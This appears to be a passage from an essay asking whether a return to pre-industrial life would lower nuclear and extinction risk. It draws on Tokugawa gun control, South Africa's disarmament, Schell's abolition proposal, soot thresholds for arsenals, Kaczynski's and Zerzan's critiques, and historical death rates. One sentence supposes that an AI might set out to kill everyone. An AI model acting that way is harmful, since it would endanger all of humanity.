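Governments need working industry to destroy the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to American power stations as fuel. Plutonium is harder to get rid of, because it has to be either burned in reactors or mixed with waste and buried. In a planned retreat from industry, governments could finish this work first, but a sudden collapse would leave the remaining material in place and unguarded.

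### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a society that gave up a weapon. Guns spread there quickly after Portuguese traders introduced them in 1543, and armies used them in large numbers during the civil wars that followed. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. He also thought the episode proved that a country could be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt (1979), who reviewed the book for the alumni magazine of Perrin's college in *a giant step back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

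Japanese historians reject the story too. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, sets out their evidence. In 1588 the ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly targeted swords, because carrying swords marked a man as a warrior. Peasants kept guns to hunt and to drive boar and deer off their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1745 the 955 households in the villages on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns, and by 1836 the number had risen to 586. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns while warriors had 200.

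After a great uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. His successor gave them back in 1639.

Perrin was partly right. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), a blog post and so a weak source, quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth as arguing that the shogunate, Japan's military government, deliberately ended gun-making and innovation in the seventeenth century. Official production fell steeply. Gunsmiths in Sakai, a main centre of the trade, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by the end of the century. But villagers wanted guns, so local smiths made unlicensed ones and people traded them in secret. Even a strict government on a group of islands could not completely control a technology that any good blacksmith could copy.

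Japan succeeded in controlling how people used guns. According to Enomoto, the government punished private violence severely, and in 1610 it even threatened to kill everyone in any village that fought its neighbours with weapons over land or water. Lords and peasants also informally understood that neither would shoot at the other. Rebels brought guns to protests and fired them as signals. Villages kept registers and decided who could hold a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

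Japan's control of guns before 1853 is a poor precedent for abandoning a technology and a better one for living with it under rules. Those rules were also unusually easy to maintain, because Japan had one dominant government and fought no foreign wars for more than two centuries, so old-fashioned guns were good enough. They stopped being good enough in 1853, when Americans arrived in steam warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within a few decades Japan had a modern army and a growing arms industry. A world without industry would face no outside power, but nearly 200 governments would have to follow the rules instead of one.

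### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. By 1989 it had six, each with 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, according to NTI, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes. President Frederik Willem de Klerk ordered the destruction of all six and a partly built seventh in February 1990, and told parliament about them three years later.

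De Klerk said South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons mainly because the Cold War was ending and 50,000 Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. He denied that he wanted to keep the bombs from a future black-led government, though many people have suspected it. Whatever his motives, South Africa no longer faced a threat that nuclear weapons could deter. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan all have nuclear-armed rivals, so South Africa's decision is weak evidence of when they would disarm.

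South Africa's nuclear disarmament shows how hard it is to verify that a country has given up its weapons, even when its government wants the inspectors to succeed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in April 1993 with access to thousands of pages of documents, but they had trouble reconstructing how much uranium the country had made because officials had destroyed the programme's records. South African History Online dates the agency's final confirmation to August 1994, so verifying the end of a programme with six bombs took sixteen months.

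Larger programmes would be much harder to check. In the 1990s the United States found that it could account for 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its records showed. Most of the difference was probably measurement error and waste stuck in old pipes, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for several hundred bombs. Inspectors in a disarmed world would have to accept uncertainties of that size, or find some other way to reassure governments.

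South Africa also kept the uranium from its bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that it still had about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and another 55 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent, all under international inspection. The weapons-grade uranium alone would make about six more bombs of the old design. South Africa is the best example of disarmament, and even it kept the material, knowledge and industry to start again, though it hasn't done so in more than thirty years.

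### Disarming without giving up industry

Most campaigners against nuclear weapons want to abolish the weapons while keeping industry. Their main legal instrument is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017 and which took effect in January 2021. It bans making, testing, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires members to help victims of past use and testing. The treaty has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed it, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

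None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, so it has not yet removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons and landmines. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the opening of the treaty's first review conference on 30 November 2026 that only total elimination could guarantee that nobody would use nuclear weapons again (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued that international tension makes disarmament more urgent and does not justify delay (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). He may be right about the urgency, but South Africa itself disarmed when tension was falling.

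Guterres's argument leaves open the problem that states could rebuild their weapons. The American writer Jonathan Schell tried to turn that into an advantage in *The Abolition* (1984). If every nuclear power dismantled its weapons but kept the ability to make new ones, a state that cheated would know that its victims could rearm and retaliate. That threat would still deter an attack, though retaliation would take weeks or months instead of minutes. The historian Martin Sherwin, interviewed in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, says that Schell was answering complaints that his previous book had described the horrors of nuclear war without offering a way to abolish the weapons.

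Critics on the left and in the establishment disliked Schell's plan for much the same reason. McFarlane (1984) objected in *The Abolition*, a review in a Canadian peace newspaper, that the plan was still based on deterrence. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Schell's answer almost cancelled out the noble sentiments he had started from. Neither complaint shows that the plan would fail. A reader wrote to the magazine that, if Schell was right, deterrence did not need actual weapons, and that the reviewer had ignored this argument.

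The breakdown of the agreement would be a more serious problem. If inspectors caught one state enriching uranium in secret, its rivals would start rebuilding at once, and whoever finished first would have a monopoly on nuclear weapons for some weeks. It could use that time to bomb the others' plants, or threaten to, and each government would know this. Rebuilding could therefore turn into a race in which states gained by striking early, unless they kept their plants deep underground or spread over many sites.

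The size of this risk depends on how often the agreement would break down. If it broke down once every fifty years on average, and one breakdown in twenty led to the use of nuclear weapons, the hazard would be 0.1 per cent a year. That is about a tenth of the common estimate for any nuclear use today, and a war fought with a few newly built bombs would be much smaller than one fought with today's arsenals. The assumed rates are invented, though, and if the agreement broke down every ten years and half the breakdowns led to nuclear war, the hazard would be 5 per cent a year.

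In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell accepts that states could never completely erase the capacity to build nuclear weapons. He also concedes that if a country like Russia broke an abolition agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm. But he thinks experts get stuck because they list obstacles before asking about the goal. If all the nuclear powers committed to abolition at the start, he argues, Russia and China would have a strong reason to stop anyone else from getting the bomb, and disputes that now look hopeless might become manageable. His argument is plausible for small states such as North Korea, but it doesn't explain what would bring the great powers to commit to abolition.

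Governments could also aim for arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter. The maximum size depends on how much soot each explosion produces. In Xia's study, famine alone would reach Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation at roughly 17.5 Tg of soot. The table divides that amount by several estimates of the soot from one 100-kiloton explosion over a city, to give a number of explosions.

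| Source of the soot estimate | Soot per explosion | Explosions needed to reach 17.5 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| Xia's war between India and Pakistan | 0.15 Tg | about 120 |
| Xia's war between the United States, Russia and others | 0.034 Tg | about 510 |
| Middle values in the earlier soot table | 0.0045 Tg | about 3,900 |
| Low values in the earlier soot table | 0.0006 Tg | about 29,000 |

If the low estimates are right, the world's arsenals are already too small to devastate civilisation through famine. On the highest estimate, the nine nuclear states could keep only about 120 warheads of this size in total, or 13 each, without being able to do so. These figures assume that every explosion produces the same amount of soot, but an attacker would probably hit the cities with the most fuel first, so the higher estimates are the safer guide for a small arsenal.

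Even under a limit of 120 warheads, a hundred aimed at American cities could kill tens of millions of people directly. But the rest of the world could still grow food, and countries outside the war could help the survivors.

Very small arsenals would also make cheating more rewarding. If Russia and the United States each had 1,500 warheads, a hidden store of 50 would hardly change the balance. If each had agreed to keep 13, the side that hid 50 more would have nearly five times as many warheads as its rival.

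## Whether a pre-industrial world would be better

Even if the world could give up industry slowly enough that nobody starved, and could stop it from coming back, people might not want to. The best-known arguments for giving up industry concern freedom and would apply even if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. Another argument is that a poor world might survive so long that far more people would live in total.

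### Kaczynski and Zerzan on freedom

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, and newspapers printed his essay after he threatened to kill more. His crimes don't settle whether his reasoning is sound. In the essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski (1995) accepts that industry has lengthened lives in rich countries but still calls it a disaster for humanity.

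He thinks people need what he calls the power process, which means working on their own initiative towards a goal that matters and usually reaching it. For a forager, finding food is such a goal. In an industrial society, most people get food by doing as they are told at work, and no individual can do anything about a war or a nuclear accident. People fill the gap with surrogate activities, such as sport or science, which he thinks seldom satisfy them for long.

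Kaczynski also argues that a technology can reduce freedom even if nobody is forced to adopt it. When cars were new, people who preferred to walk lost nothing. Then cities spread out until most people needed a car to reach work, and drivers had to accept licences, insurance and traffic laws. Each step looked like a gain, so people never had a chance to refuse the overall change.

He argues that a society can't keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad ones, because modern medicine needs the same chemistry, physics and computing as everything else. For the world as a whole he has a point, since the industry behind modern hospitals would also let somebody build a bomb. But individual countries can have modern medicine without nuclear weapons. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons, and one of these, Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, has a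 life expectancy of about 81.

There is some evidence that people can be content without industrial wealth. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in small communities with very little money, who rated their life satisfaction 6.8 out of 10 on average, similar to the average in many rich countries. The communities did have contact with industry, though, and many had some access to medicines or manufactured tools. In 1753 Benjamin Franklin wrote that colonists captured by Native Americans often ran back to them after friends had paid a ransom. This suggests that a freer life can be very attractive, but the colonists were fleeing a strict farming society without industry, and a return to pre-industrial life would restore roughly that kind of society.

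The American anarchist John Zerzan would go back further and have people live as foragers. In *Future Primitive* he blames the division of labour for the present crisis, and elsewhere he traces it to farming and even to language and art. Before farming, the Earth supported perhaps 1 to 10 million people, so his world would have at most a hundredth as many people as a pre-industrial world of a billion farmers.

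Writers who admire foragers often cite their leisure. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari spent about 17 hours a week getting food, but when he added toolmaking and housework, the total came to more than 40. Kaczynski later accused Zerzan and others, in an essay, of romanticising foragers and ignoring their hard work and violence, though he still preferred their way of life to an industrial one. Morris (2024), a fellow anarchist, objects in *Civilization And Its Discontents* that a free society needs farming and advanced technology.

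The historian Theodore Roszak comes closer to the argument from nuclear danger when he allows, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, that humans perhaps "cannot be trusted with anything that gets much beyond water wheels and windmills". He also observes that some of the critics of technology flew to their conferences on a Boeing 747.

### How long a pre-industrial world might last

A world without industry would build no new weapons and no AI, so its main dangers would be the ones humans have always faced. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how large those natural dangers could be in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They ruled out high risks by the same reasoning that lets us rule out a very high nuclear hazard after 81 years without a nuclear war, but they used a far longer record.

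*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower still. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the annual risk that gives a 10 per cent chance of survival to 1 in 870,000.

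Survivorship bias matters more here than it does for nuclear war, because extinction leaves no survivors. If science always takes a very long time to develop, every scientist will see a long record of survival, however high the risk was. But if science can develop early by chance, then under a high risk most species that survived to develop it would have done so early, and their scientists would see a short record. On that assumption, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the bias changes their limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if early science is virtually impossible, which they find implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

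The limits don't cover nuclear weapons or AI, since no earlier generation lived with them. An illustration in the same paper uses a one in a thousand chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. If that is right, and the chance of war in 1962 was at least one in three, as President Kennedy estimated, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the highest natural limit. But 1962 was an exceptional year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear weapons is about 1 in 105,000 a year, and the nuclear experts' median is about 1 in 14,000.

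Industry offers some protection against nature. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately hitting it, which no pre-industrial society could do. Asteroids at least 1 km wide strike about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km wide about once every 6 million. One recent estimate puts volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, although an older estimate was one every 1.1 million. On the recent figure, a pre-industrial world that lasted 870,000 years would face about fifty such eruptions, without freight ships to move grain or factories to make emergency foods.

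Such eruptions could starve hundreds of millions of people but probably would not kill everyone. The largest of the past two million years, Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it. If the total natural risk of extinction is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, eliminating it would lower the overall risk by less than the superforecasters think nuclear weapons add. A pre-industrial world would therefore probably be safer from extinction than today's, as long as it did not industrialise again.

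### Whether more people would live in it

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in 1971 that every Cadillac reduces the number of people who can live in the future, because it uses up resources that could have made ploughs. A similar argument based on the risk of extinction is stronger. The table compares a pre-industrial world with risk at the lowest natural limit to an industrial world whose risk never falls below one in six per century, which is Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk for the next hundred years. It assumes that every catastrophe in the industrial world causes extinction and that both populations stay constant, so births a year equal population divided by life expectancy.

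| | Industrial world | Pre-industrial world |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Life expectancy | 80 years | 30 years |
| Births a year | 100 million | 33 million |
| Average duration | 550 years | 870,000 years |
| Total births | 55 billion | 29 trillion |
| Total years of life | 4.4 trillion | 870 trillion |

The pre-industrial world has about 500 times as many births and 200 times as many years of life. Counting births overstates its advantage, because a baby who dies after a week counts as much as someone who lives to 80.

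This advantage disappears if the industrial world's failure leaves survivors. If they live as pre-industrial farmers for the next 870,000 years, their future is the same as in a deliberate return, and the industrial centuries before it added lives. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where people live to cause extinction, and nuclear war is unlikely to do that. An AI that set out to kill everyone might succeed.

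The industrial world might also get through its time of perils and last as long as the pre-industrial one. Let *s* be the chance of that, *x* the chance that a failure means extinction, and *r* the number of lives in an industrial year for each life in a pre-industrial one. Leaving out the few centuries before a failure, staying industrial gives more lives on average when

$$rs + (1-s)(1-x) > 1$$

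which is the same as

$$s > \frac{x}{r-1+x}$$

The table below gives the smallest chance of lasting safety that would make staying industrial the better choice. With the figures above, *r* is 3 for births and 8 for years of life. The lower two values of *x* come from the ratio of forecast extinctions to forecast catastrophes in the 2022 tournament.

| Chance that a failure means extinction | Counting births | Counting years of life |
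|---|---|---|
| Certain | 33% | 12.5% |
| 1 in 15 (nuclear experts) | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 54 (superforecasters) | 0.9% | 0.3% |

If failure always meant extinction, someone who gave industrial society less than a one-in-eight chance of ever becoming safe should prefer the pre-industrial world on either count. Even a very small chance of safety would justify keeping industry if failure usually left survivors.

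Survivors might rebuild, however, and face the same dangers again. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* raises the possibility of a series of collapses, each harder to recover from. If each collapse had a 1 in 54 chance of ending in extinction, the chance of extinction over fifty collapses would be about 61 per cent. A deliberate return to pre-industrial life has the same problem, because people would have to avoid industry for 870,000 years, more than seventy times as long as farming has existed. If they industrialised again after a few thousand years, they would only have postponed the danger.

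The argument also assumes that adding lives makes the future better, even if those lives are short and poor. Many philosophers reject this assumption because it implies that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives could be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

### Degrowth

Most critics of economic growth don't want to abandon industry, though they are sometimes accused of it. Degrowth is a planned reduction in the energy and materials that rich countries use, and its supporters generally want to keep modern medicine and electric power. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) estimated that ten billion people could have decent housing, health care, refrigeration and phones in 2050 with less than half the energy the world uses today.

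In *Decolonizing the Degrowth Movements*, Wilbert criticises the degrowth movement from a more radical position. The degrowth writer Jason Hickel suggests judging new technologies by a precautionary principle. Wilbert thinks this would be a significant step but not enough, and he points out that a picture of a bullet train illustrates one of Hickel's articles.

Degrowth would avoid most of the suffering of pre-industrial life but would do little about nuclear weapons. In the 2050 scenario, the world uses about as much energy as it did in the 1960s, when governments had more than 30,000 warheads.

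### Living conditions before industry

The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) collected death rates from many historical societies and found that, on average, about 27 per cent of children died in their first year and 46 per cent before adulthood. The averages for hunter-gatherers were almost the same. Today about 4 per cent of children die before the age of 15. The historian James Riley estimated that world life expectancy was a little under 30 years in 1800; it is about 73 now.

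Life expectancy was low mainly because so many children died. A hunter-gatherer who reached 45 could expect to live roughly another 20 years. Estimates for past populations are uncertain, because infants are often missing from records and graves.

Hunger was common even in fairly rich countries. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that the poorest tenth of the workforce in late eighteenth-century France ate too little to do regular work. The French famine of 1693–94 killed more than a million people, out of a population of about 20 million. In 2024, about 8 per cent of people worldwide were undernourished.

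Historians disagree about how poor most people were. Michail Moatsos (2021) put about three-quarters of the world's population in extreme poverty in 1820. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel (2023) argue from wages and heights that extreme poverty was not the normal condition before capitalism, and that colonial rule and forced changes in farming made it worse in many places. If they are right, people in a pre-industrial world might eat better than is usually assumed, but the evidence on child deaths would not change.

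Rates of violence are harder to compare. Late medieval western Europe had perhaps 20 to 40 homicides a year per 100,000 people, according to the criminologist Manuel Eisner. The rate there is now about 1, and the worldwide rate is between 5 and 6. Some of the difference is due to better medicine, which saves victims who would once have died of their wounds. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimates that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths on average in societies without states. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that Pinker's list over-represents unusually violent sites.

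Coerced labour was also widespread. The writer Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three-quarters of people alive in the late eighteenth century were in some form of bondage. That figure comes from a rough count in the 1770s that treated nearly everyone under a despotic government as unfree, so it is probably too high for slavery and serfdom alone. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimate that 50 million people, about 0.6 per cent of humanity, were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021. But industry also increased coercion in some places. Demand from cotton mills helped raise the number of enslaved people in the United States from about 700,000 in 1790 to 4 million in 1860.

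A new pre-industrial world could improve on the old ones, because its people would know about germs. They could boil water and wash their hands before delivering a baby without needing factories. Life expectancy in Sweden was about 45 in the 1870s, when the country was still mostly rural.

If a very large nuclear war killed half of humanity, it would need an annual probability of about 4 per cent to cause as many deaths, on average, as losing industry would. Most estimates for such a war are between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent. The 4 per cent figure assumes that life expectancy would fall from 73 to 30. In a population of constant size, the share of people who die each year is one divided by life expectancy, so it would rise from 1.4 to 3.3 per cent, or by about 2 percentage points. If life expectancy fell only to 45, the annual probability of war would still have to be about 1.7 per cent.

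This comparison leaves out the harm to survivors if the war also ended industry. But those survivors would then live in the conditions that a deliberate return to a pre-industrial world would impose on everyone.

Ord said in an interview with Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books that the benefits of technology as a whole have far exceeded its everyday risks. But he added that people haven't lived with rapid technological progress for enough generations to know how bad its rare disasters could be.

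### A permanent halt as a loss

Bostrom objects to permanent stagnation because it would keep civilisation from reaching technological maturity, a state in which it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. His objection applies even if stagnation kills no one. A permanently agricultural world would fall far short of maturity even if it lasted a million years.

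In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also counts a permanent loss of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. Pre-industrial farmers could still have cities, books and laws, so they would not have lost civilisation. Their world is closer to another of his examples, a world that chooses to give up technological progress for ever. Ord thinks natural disasters would certainly destroy such a world eventually. He told Fitch that humanity has about a million years left if it lasts as long as a typical species, but could last far longer if it reached other stars. He also thinks everyday life could become as good as today's best moments.

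Someone who gives no weight to unrealised achievements can answer that this loss harms no one, because the people who would have settled other planets never exist to miss anything, and humanity as a whole has no ambitions that could be frustrated. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord once found this kind of reasoning comforting. The magazine's reviewer thinks his case for caring about the distant future is still incomplete.

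But a person who ignores everyone who might never exist must also ignore the trillions of births in a long-lasting pre-industrial world. The argument from numbers then fails, leaving only the effect on people who are alive now or will be born anyway. For them, more freedom and no nuclear weapons would have to outweigh much shorter lives.

Someone could also value future lives but not future achievements. On that view a permanent halt is no loss in itself, but the earlier calculation of births and years of life matters a great deal, and so do the deaths of children. If 46 per cent died before adulthood, as in the historical records, about 15 million children would die each year in a pre-industrial world of one billion people. That is nearly three times as many as die now, in a population about an eighth the size, and the deaths would continue at that rate for as long as the halt lasted.
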